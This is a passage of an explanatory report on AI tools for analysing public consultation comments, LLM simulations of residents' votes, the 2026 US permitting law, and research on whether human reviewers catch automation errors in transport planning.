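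Some opponents of the draft see room for improvement in the existing process. Rob Larson, a tribal council treasurer in Michigan, told WMUK that the process could be improved and that tribes could help if they were "brought to the table" (*West Michigan tribes raise concerns over a bill*, 2026). In a letter, members of Congress from both parties also accepted that reviews could be more efficient, but not at the expense of consultation (NCSHPO, *Across the Aisle, Across Chambers*, 2026).

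The reformers' complaint about enormous study areas is reasonable, but it does not justify consulting people later. An agency could limit a study of views to three miles and still ask tribes what lies within that distance before it writes its findings. Identifying historic places depends more on outside knowledge than any other step, so it is the worst one for an agency to complete alone. An AI platform would make agencies more likely to do so if officials treated its automatically generated report as a nearly finished review.

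Barrington reports that even the Institute for Progress criticised the draft for giving tribes only 60 days to review an agency's findings and treating silence as a waiver. A tribe may stay silent because it has no concerns, but it may also have too few staff, be waiting for its elders or be unwilling to reveal a location. An agency needs to find out why a tribe has not answered before it concludes that an area has no sites, just as it needs to find out why part of a site map is empty.

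The draft has not taken effect. On 4 December 2026, ACHP announced that the rulemaking was incomplete and that the 2004 rules remained in force, except where they conflicted with a permitting act that had just become law.

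## AI that sorts public comments or simulates residents

Agencies have begun to use language models to help read the thousands of letters that a large transport project can attract. Researchers are also testing whether the same models can simulate residents and predict how a community would respond to a plan. The two uses are easy to confuse because both produce a report of what "residents" think. An official can check a sorting tool's output against the letters, but a simulation generates opinions that no resident has expressed, so the only way to check them is to ask real people.

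### How a tool splits and groups letters

Environmental reviewers call each separate point in a letter or other piece of correspondence a comment. *CommentNEPA* (2025), a set of slides from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives the example of a Hawaii wildlife agency that supported a change to a federal rule about migratory birds, wanted projects to monitor their effects on birds, and preferred one way of compensating for harm over another. Reviewers would file these points under four headings: general support, monitoring, impact on wildlife and compensatory mitigation. The laboratory estimates that each comment takes about five minutes, so 12,000 comments would take 1,000 hours.

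CommentNEPA is the tool that the laboratory's PermitAI project built for this job. It works in steps:

1. Summarise the letter.
2. Extract each concern, with the sentences that express it. Staff who do this by hand call it bracketing.
3. Criticise the summary and the list of concerns, try again, and keep the best version.
4. Assign each concern to one or more categories, which experts can set in advance.
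5. Summarise the concerns in each category, with references to the original letters.

The program stores every input and output, so a specialist can trace a line in the final summary back to a letter and correct the summary. The program also scores its own work, and when a specialist gives a different score, it adjusts its instructions to bring the two scores closer. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) reports that staff at several federal agencies were trying a test version.

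### Tests of CommentNEPA

A simpler approach is to give a chatbot a letter and ask for a table of the comments in it. PNNL tested single requests of this kind in 2024 and reported the results in *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024). The model marked comments inconsistently, and its categories were not always useful. If, for example, one request produces 14 comments and a repeat produces 11, someone has to reread the letter to find out which is right. PNNL adds that chat-style use is hard to explain or control, can produce invented content and may even increase experts' work.

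The laboratory then tested CommentNEPA on 250 letters, 150 about a plan for solar power on public land in the western United States and 100 about the migratory-bird rule. The run took about five minutes. On the solar letters, 78% of the text the tool selected as comments matched the experts' selections (precision), but the tool found only 20% of the text the experts had selected (recall). Results for the bird letters were almost the same.

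The tool did not necessarily miss 80% of people's concerns, because the experts tended to mark longer passages, and a tool that quotes one sentence from a five-sentence paragraph can still capture the point. For one letter, the experts' only category was livestock grazing, while the tool also listed future transmission lines, wildlife habitat and local communities.

The tool selected a smaller share of the text as letters got longer. This is a more serious weakness, because long letters may be the ones with survey data or a detailed history of a place. The laboratory described the evaluation as partial and ran it without feedback from experts. Language models have improved since April 2025, so the 20% figure may understate what such a tool can do now.

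### The UK Department for Transport's tool

The UK's Department for Transport runs around 55 consultations a year, some with hundreds of thousands of responses. It built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with The Alan Turing Institute, using Google's Gemini language models. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the models read the responses in shuffled order over several runs and propose themes, and another step merges duplicates. Officials review the list, then the models identify which themes each response mentions. A theme counts for a response only if it appears in a majority of runs.

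The department ran a blind test in which people and the tool analysed the same responses separately. It also tested the tool in live consultations, where officials started from the tool's output and corrected it.

| Measure | Blind test | Live consultations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of people's final themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| Share of the tool's themes that matched people's | 50% | 91% |
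| Accuracy in assigning themes to responses (F₁, maximum 1) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

F₁ combines precision and recall in one number, so a tool scores well only if it finds most of the right themes without adding many wrong ones.

In the blind test, the tool missed 41 of the 165 themes that people had found across 11 questions. Half of the themes it produced matched none of theirs. Some of these may have been valid points that the people had overlooked or thought unimportant, and others may have been invented. The department cannot say how many there were of each, because a language model did the matching.

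The higher live figures do not show that the tool worked better in practice, because an official who starts from a list is more likely to accept what is on it and less likely to notice what is missing. The department acknowledges this risk. It had also upgraded the models for some of the live consultations. The blind result is a fairer guide to what the tool finds by itself than the "up to 90% accuracy" that Google advertises.

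#### Comparison with human analysts

People also disagree about what a response means. The department measured agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across ten questions, people's average agreement with one another was 0.52, and the tool's agreement with people was 0.56. The department concludes that the tool performs comparably to human experts.

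The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. On eight of the ten questions, the tool was compared with trained crowd-workers hired online. On another, the reviewers had started from the tool's answers. Only the remaining question compared the tool blind with the department's own researchers. They agreed with each other at 0.77 and with the tool at 0.60, though on just 50 responses. The tool seems to match crowd-workers but may not match experienced analysts.

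Reviewers found that the tool sometimes read "too much between the lines" or got wrong whether a person was for or against something. The models' own confidence appeared close to total for every assignment, including the wrong ones, so staff cannot use it to choose which responses to check, as the department had hoped to do.

The department also checked whether the tool was less accurate for particular groups, using three questions answered by about 1,200 people. It found no systematic pattern by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. But the respondents came from an online panel, and only 11 were 70 or older and only seven had no formal qualifications. The test also covered only how the tool assigned themes. It gives little assurance that the tool would find a theme that only older residents raise.

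#### Savings

The Department for Transport estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, which would total £1.5 million to £4 million a year across all its consultations. It estimates that the first four consultations saved £500,000. These figures assume that people would otherwise have analysed every response thoroughly. In very large consultations, government analysts sometimes read only a sample, so the actual savings may be smaller. However, the tool processes every response, which is an advantage over sampling.

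US transport officials make similar claims with less evidence. Steven Bradbury, deputy secretary of the U.S. Department of Transportation, said AI helps staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). The article gives no error rate and does not identify who checks the results.

### One letter about a burial ground

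Suppose that 5,000 people write to an agency about the imagined highway widening, and a tool produces this count:

| Subject | Letters |
|---|---:|
| Shorter journeys | 2,100 |
| Noise | 1,400 |
| Cost | 900 |
| Heritage | 40 |

Thirty-nine of the 40 heritage letters are about an old mill. The other is from a woman whose great-grandparents buried three children beside an orchard on the route. The graves have no stones and are not on any map.

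The tool may extract her comment correctly and file it under heritage, but still leave the graves out of its summary. The summary might read, "Some residents were concerned about local heritage, especially the old mill." That is accurate, but an archaeologist who reads it has no reason to visit the orchard. If the final report covers only the three most common subjects, it leaves out even that sentence. The agency learns almost nothing new from the 1,400th letter about noise, but it might move the road because of the letter about the graves.

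The British review step would probably not catch the omission. To help officials decide how many responses to read, the Department for Transport built a calculator that assumes each main theme appears in at least a certain share of responses. In its example, with 5,000 responses, 15 themes and a minimum share of 5%, the recommended sample is 120 randomly chosen responses. The chance of missing a theme that appears in 5% of responses is about 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2%. But the chance that the sample includes the one letter about the graves is 120 ÷ 5,000, or 2.4%.

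The department recognises this difficulty, and CAT separately looks for "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy. Officials' final lists for the live consultations contained 749 of these, and the tool had found 90% of them. This figure is hard to interpret because officials usually read only a sample, so if both they and the tool missed a point raised by one person, it did not count as an error. The blind test did not score rare themes separately.

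Researchers could run a better test by adding 50 invented letters, each with one decisive fact, to a copy of an old consultation. They could then count how many of those facts appeared in the final report with the correct location.

An agency could also send every letter that describes a specific unrecorded place to a specialist, however few people mention it. CAT already has an optional step that flags particular kinds of response, such as personal experiences and technical expertise. If a similar filter picked out 200 of the 5,000 letters, reading them at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. Most would probably contain nothing new, but reading them would cost far less than finding graves during construction.

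Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, is instead trying out AI that only sorts responses into categories its analysts have defined, according to its *AI Public Disclosure Statement*. Because the tool can't add categories, it can neither invent a theme nor identify one the analysts hadn't thought of. TfL therefore still depends on its human analysis, which continues alongside the trial, to find new subjects.

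The British government has a similar tool called Consult. *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation*, a press release from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), announced that officials would soon use it on major consultations without reading every response. They would still review the themes and check how the tool had sorted the responses. They could also search the responses, but a search would find the graves only if somebody thought to look for them.

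### Simulated votes in Chicago and Houston

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), Yan, Dai and Nie, engineers at Northwestern University, asked language models to vote as residents. They argue that conventional models often recommend policies the public will not support, and that surveys and hearings are slow and expensive. They wanted to know whether simulated voters could show which policies might be acceptable.

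The ballot had 27 transit policies, one for each combination of three settings:

- a bus fare of $0.75, $1.25 or $1.75
- a sales tax for transit of 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%
- a charge for each car trip of nothing, $0.50 or $1

The researchers assigned one agent to each of Chicago's 77 community areas and Houston's 88 "super neighborhoods". They gave the agents the cost and travel time of bus and car trips under each policy. They told the agents to consider their community's income after taxes and fares, what would be left for non-essential spending, and how easily people could reach work, shops and healthcare.

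For Chicago, the researchers compared three types of agent. The first relied on what the language model had learned about the agent's community in training. The second also received local data on incomes, spending and transit use. The third represented an average resident of the whole city.

They also tried three voting rules with the first type of agent. Agents approved exactly five policies, approved any number, or ranked five. In ranked voting, the policy with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes pass to those agents' next choices. This repeats until one policy has a majority. The same policy won under all three rules, so the researchers used ranked voting for the remaining tests.

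The benchmark was an optimisation model that estimates how well off each traveller would be under every policy. The table shows the policy that won most often in ten rounds of ranked voting and the policy with the highest total benefit in the benchmark.

| City and method | Rounds won | Sales tax | Fare | Car charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chicago, GPT-4o | 10 | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, GPT-4o with local data | 8 | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
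| Chicago, GPT-4o as average residents | 8 | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, Claude 3.5 | 6 | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, Claude 3.5 with local data | 8 | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, optimisation model | – | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Houston, GPT-4o | 10 | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Houston, optimisation model | – | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the agents broadly agreed with the optimisation model, except that they were less willing to accept taxes. The difference was large in Houston, where the agents chose the lowest tax on offer and the optimisation model chose the highest. The agents' preferences followed some sensible patterns. Agents for poorer areas tended to resist higher taxes, for example, and GPT-4o's agents for areas where many households have no car were more favourable to charging drivers.

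The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The agents used travel times and costs from the same model that served as the benchmark. That model assumes a square city with residents spread evenly across it, so it has no real neighbourhoods. Most importantly, no residents of Chicago or Houston voted in either the simulation or the benchmark, so the study compares two sets of assumptions about residents rather than testing the agents against what people there want.

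In simulated votes by 77 AI agents representing Chicago residents, switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 changed the winning tax, even though the city's actual residents were the same. All the agents in each vote used the same language model, so they may have shared its errors.

### Agents built from survey answers

For *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) surveyed German adults in summer 2025 about a policy of approving no new petrol or diesel cars from 2035. Respondents rated, from 1 to 6, how willing they would be to vote for a party that supported the policy. The researchers then created LLM agents to represent 514 of the respondents, giving each agent 57 details about the person, such as age, income, politics, driving habits and views on climate change.

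The simulation ran for 16 rounds, each representing three months. In every round, GPT-4o mini received an agent's profile, the agent's recent answers and the current level of support among all the agents, nationally and in the agent's state. The model then gave a new answer for that agent. In some runs, the researchers added events such as higher electricity prices or protests.

Each agent began with its respondent's actual answer, so their answers matched exactly at the start. The researchers did not survey the same people again, so they could not check whether the agents' later answers matched changes in those people's views.

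There are reasons to doubt that they do. Even without outside events, large numbers of agents moved from the middle of the scale to the strongest support, even though the prompt told them to treat their original answer as an anchor and change it only for a clear reason. This may be partly due to a feedback loop in which agents see rising support and raise their own, which pushes the next round's figures higher.

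The agents' answers also varied with the language of the prompt and the emphasis of the profile, without any corresponding change in the people they represented. With neutral profiles and no outside events, most agents that started in the middle ended at 6 when the prompt was in German, but answers spread across 4 to 6 when it was in English. One agent that started at 6 stayed there when its profile emphasised climate concern, and fell to 4 when it did not.

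Torkayesh and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and warn that the simulation may exaggerate biases in the language model's training data. They advise against treating the results as an accurate picture of what citizens believe or how they will behave.

### Could simulated residents replace consultation?

Neither study proposes abolishing consultation, but it is easy to argue that an agency could skip the hearings if a simulation predicted public opinion accurately. Consultations are unrepresentative because people choose whether to attend meetings or write in, whereas a simulation could include an agent for every kind of resident and return an answer the same day.

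Suppose an agency tests this by surveying 600 people who live near the imagined highway. They include the 70 older people who cross it on foot for lunch at the church hall in Millside. The simulation predicts exactly the right total:

| Group | Simulated support | Actual support |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70 people who cross for lunch | 49 (70%) | 7 (10%) |
| 530 others | 371 (70%) | 413 (78%) |
| All 600 | 420 (70%) | 420 (70%) |

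The simulation matches the overall result perfectly but is badly wrong about the people with most to lose. The Chicago results contain a hint of this problem. Agents representing an average resident produced the same winners as 77 community agents with local data, and did so equally often. A correct overall winner would therefore be weak evidence that the simulation had represented each community accurately.

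Researchers can test for such errors by withholding some survey answers, asking the agents to predict them and comparing the predictions with the real answers for each group. They should also compare the agents with a simple statistical model to see whether the language model predicts any better. But this test needs enough real answers from each small group, so researchers would still have to survey those people.

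Even an agent that predicted every survey answer could not report a fact missing from its training data and prompt. It might generate a story about a family cemetery because such stories are common, but the story would not be evidence of one on this route. The woman who wrote about her family's graves could show an archaeologist where to look.

#### Being heard

People may also want a hearing for reasons unrelated to how well an agency can predict their views. At a meeting, a resident can ask why the road is needed, correct an official's mistake, or offer a compromise nobody had thought of. Parents in Boston objected to late consultation as well as to the new school times. An agreement with a tribe requires the consent of people who can speak for it, and an AI agent imitating a tribal leader has no authority to give that consent. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal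 permitting* argues that public comments are a way for communities and tribes to be heard and should not be treated only as data.

A hearing can be worth little if officials have already decided, and poor consultation can waste people's time. These are good reasons to hold hearings early, while the plan can still change, but not to replace them with a simulation. Officials could ignore a simulation just as easily, and there would be no participants to complain that they had been ignored.

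In interviews and workshops for the Department for Transport, people were generally comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, partly because officials would still write the final reply. But the department also cites a national survey in which only 30% of respondents said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. The interviews and workshops were about analysing comments that people had sent, so they do not show that the public would accept simulated ones.

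### Simulation before consultation

A simulation can still help an agency prepare. Simulated residents could answer a draft questionnaire, which may reveal questions that are confusing or leave out an important trade-off. The agency could also use the reasons they give to decide whom to contact. In the German study, for instance, one simulated 65-year-old woman gave the cost to people on low incomes as a reason for hesitating over the car policy. That answer could prompt an agency to interview people who depend on a cheap car, although it is not evidence of what older women think.

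Agencies can afford to run simulations of residents several times. Yan and colleagues ran their experiments from an ordinary laptop, using commercial language models. They recommend that future studies vary the instructions, check whether the simulations amplify or push aside some communities' views, and compare the agents' answers with surveys and fieldwork. An agency could follow the same advice by using at least two language models and several wordings of the instructions. If the preferred policy changes from one run to the next, officials should treat the public's view as unknown.

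The agency could also publish the predictions before the consultation opens, then compare them with what people say. If the simulation had predicted little opposition to closing the median gap at Millside, but 63 of the 70 people who cross there objected, planners would know not to rely on it for the next crossing.

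## Rules that require human review, and whether reviewers catch errors

US rules generally require an official to approve a transport project, whatever software helped to prepare the documents. Few of these rules describe how the official should check the software's work. The rules also rely on people noticing a computer's mistakes, but experiments suggest that people often miss them.

### What federal rules ask for

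Doug Burgum, secretary of the Interior Department, which manages public land that roads and railways sometimes cross, issued an order on AI that covers permitting among other subjects. According to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, an article by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the order directs staff to make sure the department keeps "oversight and accountability" and requires a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who takes part in an automated process. The term could describe a botanist who checks every claim about a rare plant, or a manager who signs a finished chapter. It does not establish whether either could reject the draft.

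The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set more detailed duties in its April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its effects before they use it. They must then monitor it, train the people who operate it, and ensure that someone can oversee it and intervene. An agency must stop using a system that fails these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

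It is unclear whether a language model that drafts an environmental impact statement (EIS) counts as high-impact. An agency could argue that the model only supplies a starting point and that the specialist's corrected version is the basis for the decision. That argument is weak if the specialist changes almost nothing. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it does not cover a state highway department's own traffic forecasts.

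The proposed ePermit Act (H.R. 4503), introduced in the House in 2025, concerned common data standards and online systems for permits. Congress later included similar duties in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a much larger permitting law. *BAAJA implementation* (Johansson, 2026) reports, from a summary of the bill, that agencies would have 60 days to publish data standards, 90 days to submit plans and 180 days to put basic digital tools into service. The tools include automated project screening, map analysis and software for analysing public comments. If the signed law keeps those deadlines, the tools are due around 1 June 2027.

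None of the three duties requires a particular person to check a screening result. But agencies would have to preserve information about each document, which could help a reviewer tell an early version from the one an official relied on. Johansson argues that such a tool should be judged by whether staff can trace its result to the information used to produce it.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2025 NEPA procedures let contractors as well as state agencies draft environmental documents, but contractors cannot make the final determinations, according to ARTBA's *Regulatory Summary U.S. Department of Transportation National Environmental Policy Act Rulemaking* (2025), a guide by a road builders' trade group. A language model is in much the same position as a contractor, since it can draft the documents but an official must still decide.

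| Rule | Who reviews | When | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior's AI order | A "human in the loop" | The phrase does not settle this | The phrase does not settle this |
| OMB memorandum | Agency staff with suitable training | Before and during use | Agency must stop a high-impact system that falls short, unless it has a waiver |
| ePermit Act (proposed) | Existing officials, as the bill concerns software | As under other laws | As under other laws |
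| Transportation Department's NEPA procedures | Federal highway, transit or rail agency, or a state that has taken over its role | Before approval | Can withhold approval |

The transport procedures also call for a "systematic interdisciplinary approach", which a single generalist checking an AI draft would not provide. ARTBA lists limits of two years and 200 pages for an environmental impact statement, and one year and 75 pages for an environmental assessment, which an agency can exceed only if it justifies doing so in writing. Shorter documents are easier to read, but deadlines give agencies a reason to accept a fast draft and spend less time checking it.

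### How courts check the result

Judges in NEPA cases have traditionally asked whether the agency took a "hard look" at a road's environmental effects. They do not decide whether the road is a good idea. An agency can fail the test by ignoring an important effect or by giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. It must also defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, which is why the judge in the Highway 23 case rejected arguments that lawyers added later.

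The Supreme Court made this test easier to pass in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had prepared an EIS of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully studied the effects of more oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects. It also held that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to include and which alternatives to compare. A flaw in the EIS would not automatically justify cancelling an approval.

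If an agency uses a language model to draft a chapter and does not disclose it, the agency would probably win a court challenge as long as the findings are sound and a reader can trace them to evidence. It would be in a weaker position if the chapter relied on a bat survey that does not exist, because courts defer to an agency's judgement about evidence and there would be no evidence to judge.

It is harder to predict how a court would treat an unexplained method. In 2015 the Wisconsin court cancelled the approval of Highway 23 because readers could not tell how the state had reached its traffic forecast. A judge who follows *Seven County* might accept a less detailed explanation. Opponents could reply that courts defer to agencies because officials have expertise, so a chapter no expert examined does not deserve the same deference. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond considers it an open question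 how much courts will defer to decisions that rely on AI, and it advises agencies and contractors to document their safeguards and the human reasoning behind each decision.

### The 2026 permitting law

BAAJA further limits what a court can do about an error. Four senators introduced it on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) confirms that the president signed it on 3 December. Some descriptions of the act come from earlier versions of the bill, so details may differ from the signed text.

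#### Which transport projects it affects

The act removes some projects from NEPA altogether. According to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*, one exclusion covers repairs to "lifeline infrastructure" that do not raise its capacity by more than 20%. If capacity rises in proportion to the number of lanes, adding one lane to a six-lane highway raises it by about 17%, which is under the limit. Widening a road from two lanes to four doubles its capacity, so this exclusion would not cover Highway 23.

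Someone has to judge whether an extra lane counts as a repair and how much capacity it adds. *Transportation Advocates Split on Senate's Big Permitting Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, according to critics, highway agencies have a history of calling new traffic lanes "auxiliary lanes" to avoid environmental review. With a 20% threshold, an engineer's capacity estimate could determine whether the public sees a NEPA study.

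The act also excludes some grants where the federal government does not have predominant control over the project. Johansson reports that projects with more than $10 million in assistance from the Department of Transportation would count as under such control. A town with a smaller grant for a safer crossing might therefore be exempt from NEPA.

For projects that still need a study, other agencies must use the lead agency's statement of purpose for NEPA compliance. According to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), the lead agency need only compare the option of building nothing with alternatives that meet both this purpose and the sponsor's goals. If a state makes four lanes its goal, the lead agency could exclude passing lanes before anyone runs a forecast. A specialist who then checked every sentence of the EIS would be reviewing a comparison that left out the cheaper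 passing-lane design.

The act keeps the one-year and two-year deadlines but makes them harder to ignore, because sponsors must approve any extension and can ask a court to enforce the deadlines. The bill as introduced also set public comment periods of 45 to 60 days, which an agency could extend to 75 only if the sponsor agreed (Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 Hopes to Modernize Federal* (2026)). If a tribe needed longer to consult its elders, the organisation that wants to build would have to agree.

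#### Errors that no longer stop construction

Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) describes new limits on lawsuits, including a 150-day deadline to sue. Only people or groups who commented on the project and allege direct harm can bring a NEPA claim, and they must file it directly in an appeals court. The deadline is a smaller change for highways, because federal law already allowed a 150-day limit if the agency published a notice of its approval.

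The change in remedies matters more, because a judge who finds a NEPA or historic-preservation error will usually order it corrected within 180 days, while the approval stays in force and work can continue. Under this rule, the Wisconsin court could have told the agencies to explain their forecast but could not have cancelled the approval. The agencies might have started building four lanes while they worked on the explanation, leaving little chance of choosing passing lanes afterwards.

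A correction could easily come too late for a burial ground, because the agency's contractor might have dug up the graves before the agency had to write a better report. Opponents can still seek a temporary halt for violations of laws other than NEPA and the historic-preservation act, so a claim under Section 4(f), which protects parks and historic sites, might stop the work.

The act also generally bars agencies from revoking or reopening a permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026 if the project has a non-federal sponsor and all its permits. One exception allows action on new information that shows an urgent and substantial harm. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* lists six exceptions, including a court order and a serious breach of the permit. The agency must prove that one applies. A reviewer who finds an AI drafting error after approval may therefore be able to do little about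 it.

#### Arguments over the law

Stephanie Pollack, who led the Federal Highway Administration in 2021 and 2022, makes a strong case for the law in the Eno Center for Transportation's *BAAJA Will Unlock Cheaper and Faster Transportation Projects* (2026). She began her career using NEPA to fight harmful projects. In her experience at the Department of Transportation, NEPA reviews delayed bridge repairs, transit and a plan to replace a highway in Syracuse with ordinary streets, while almost every major highway expansion was approved largely unchanged. More than 90% of federally funded transport projects don't need a full environmental impact statement, but sponsors still have to prove that for each project.

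Some research supports her. Streetsblog USA's *Transit Advocates Urge Action after BAAJA Vote* (2026) cites a Stanford study that found opponents sue light-rail projects under NEPA at nearly twice the rate for new highways. State transport officials also expect the permitting reform bill to reduce duplicate work and make schedules more predictable (Talking Michigan Transportation's *What a landmark permitting reform bill will mean*).

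Tony Dutzik of the Frontier Group, a research organisation, told Wilson that the public has no guarantee of learning a highway's full effects unless opponents can hold transport departments to account. The Highway 23 case partly supports both views, because the lawsuit changed the forecast but did not stop the road.

Pollack's argument is most convincing for repairs and small safety projects, which the exclusions are meant to help. It is less convincing as a reason to limit remedies for the largest projects, because overlooking a neighbourhood or burial ground would do the most harm there.

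### The case for requiring a person

Supporters of human review want somebody to be responsible for the decision. A resident can ask an official why a road must pass her house, and voters or a court can respond if the answer is bad. A vendor's program can also produce a reason, but it cannot be made to resign or face an election. Greg Stuart, who directs the transport planning organisation in Broward County, Florida, writes that AI cannot "assume responsibility for how public dollars are invested".

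People can also visit a place or phone someone who sent a letter. An agency would learn about the church lunches in Millside or the graves beside the orchard this way.

Then there are choices that no evidence can settle, such as whether losing part of a marsh is worse than cutting through a neighbourhood.

All three arguments assume a reviewer with the time and ability to do more than approve what the computer produced.

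### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. They are poor at judging an algorithm's advice, and they both accept bad advice and reject good advice.

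Green's larger worry is that such a policy can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. An agency may answer every complaint about errors by pointing to the employee who checks the output, so the requirement can protect the agency more than the public. When something goes wrong, that employee may take the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it.

He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all. If its plan relied on human oversight, the agency would also have to show evidence that the oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and approve or reject it. Before relying on AI-drafted EISs, agencies would have to test how many of the drafts' errors specialists catch.

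Much of the research behind Green's argument concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. A judge can't check that prediction before deciding. Planners can often check more, by having an archaeologist dig a test pit or a surveyor count people crossing a road. But this answers Green's objection only if agencies pay for the fieldwork, because a reviewer who has only the draft and its listed sources is closer to the judge's position.

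### Experiments on automation bias

The best experiments on automation bias, people's readiness to accept a machine's output, come from medicine and aviation, where researchers know the right answers and can plant errors.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Despite their training, the doctors in that group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. The sample was small, though, and the doctors could not examine patients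 as they would in practice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
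| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the best group graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. This matters for agencies that use AI to make up for a shortage of senior staff.

The effect is much older than language models. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a usually reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event that both groups could see on their instruments, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. An aid that lists problems can therefore lead people to stop looking for unlisted ones, which is worrying for reports that list "known" historic sites.

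These percentages do not apply directly to planning. An EIS reviewer may have weeks instead of minutes, and several agencies may read the same draft. The UK Department for Transport's tests of its comment tool are more relevant. People agreed with the tool more when they started from its themes, though improvements to some of the models may explain part of the increase.

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If a draft contains 20 errors and each reviewer catches 46% of them, like the most experienced radiologists, one reviewer would leave about 11. A second reviewer working independently would reduce that to about six (20 × 0.54 × 0.54). But if both read the same draft and neither visits the site, they are likely to miss many of the same errors, and the number left would be closer to 11.

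### Ways to make review work

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the computer's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other designs that made people slow down or ask for the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. People still followed some wrong advice, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. An agency that lets staff choose the software they like best may therefore end up with a less safe design.

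A biologist could list the species and crossings she expects to matter before opening an AI draft. An archaeologist could mark likely sites on a blank map before seeing the model's zones. Both would then have to explain any difference between their work and the AI's. The Southern Tier Expressway planners did something similar when they compared the computer's routes with their own.

Reviewers also need time. If it takes 30 minutes to check one page against its sources, a 200-page EIS takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If a manager allows two eight-hour days for the review, the reviewer has less than five minutes a page. Coding agents can write a subsection in minutes, so an office could easily produce drafts faster than its specialists could check them.

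A log of reasons may help too, if the agency uses it. In a later study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. A box marked "reviewed" would record only that someone had opened the file. An entry would be more useful if it named the source the reviewer checked, what she changed and why, and which questions she could not answer, and courts and opponents of the project could read it too.

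Human review works only if reviewers have the authority to refuse a plan or draft, which Louisville's principals and bus coordinators lacked. An agency could let a named specialist hold back a chapter and require any manager who overrules the specialist to sign a written reason. It could also plant a few errors in test drafts and count how many of them reviewers find. Green thinks an agency should gather this kind of evidence before relying on reviewers.

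### Two agencies that keep a person at the end

Broward County's planning organisation, which Stuart directs, has tried to build checks into the development of SMART METRO, a prototype that answers planners' questions with maps and analysis. *What We're Learning About AI and the Future of Transportation Planning*, Stuart's article for the Eno Center for Transportation, describes the tool, which draws on more than 140 datasets about transport, housing, safety, land use, population and the environment, and has a $2 million federal grant.

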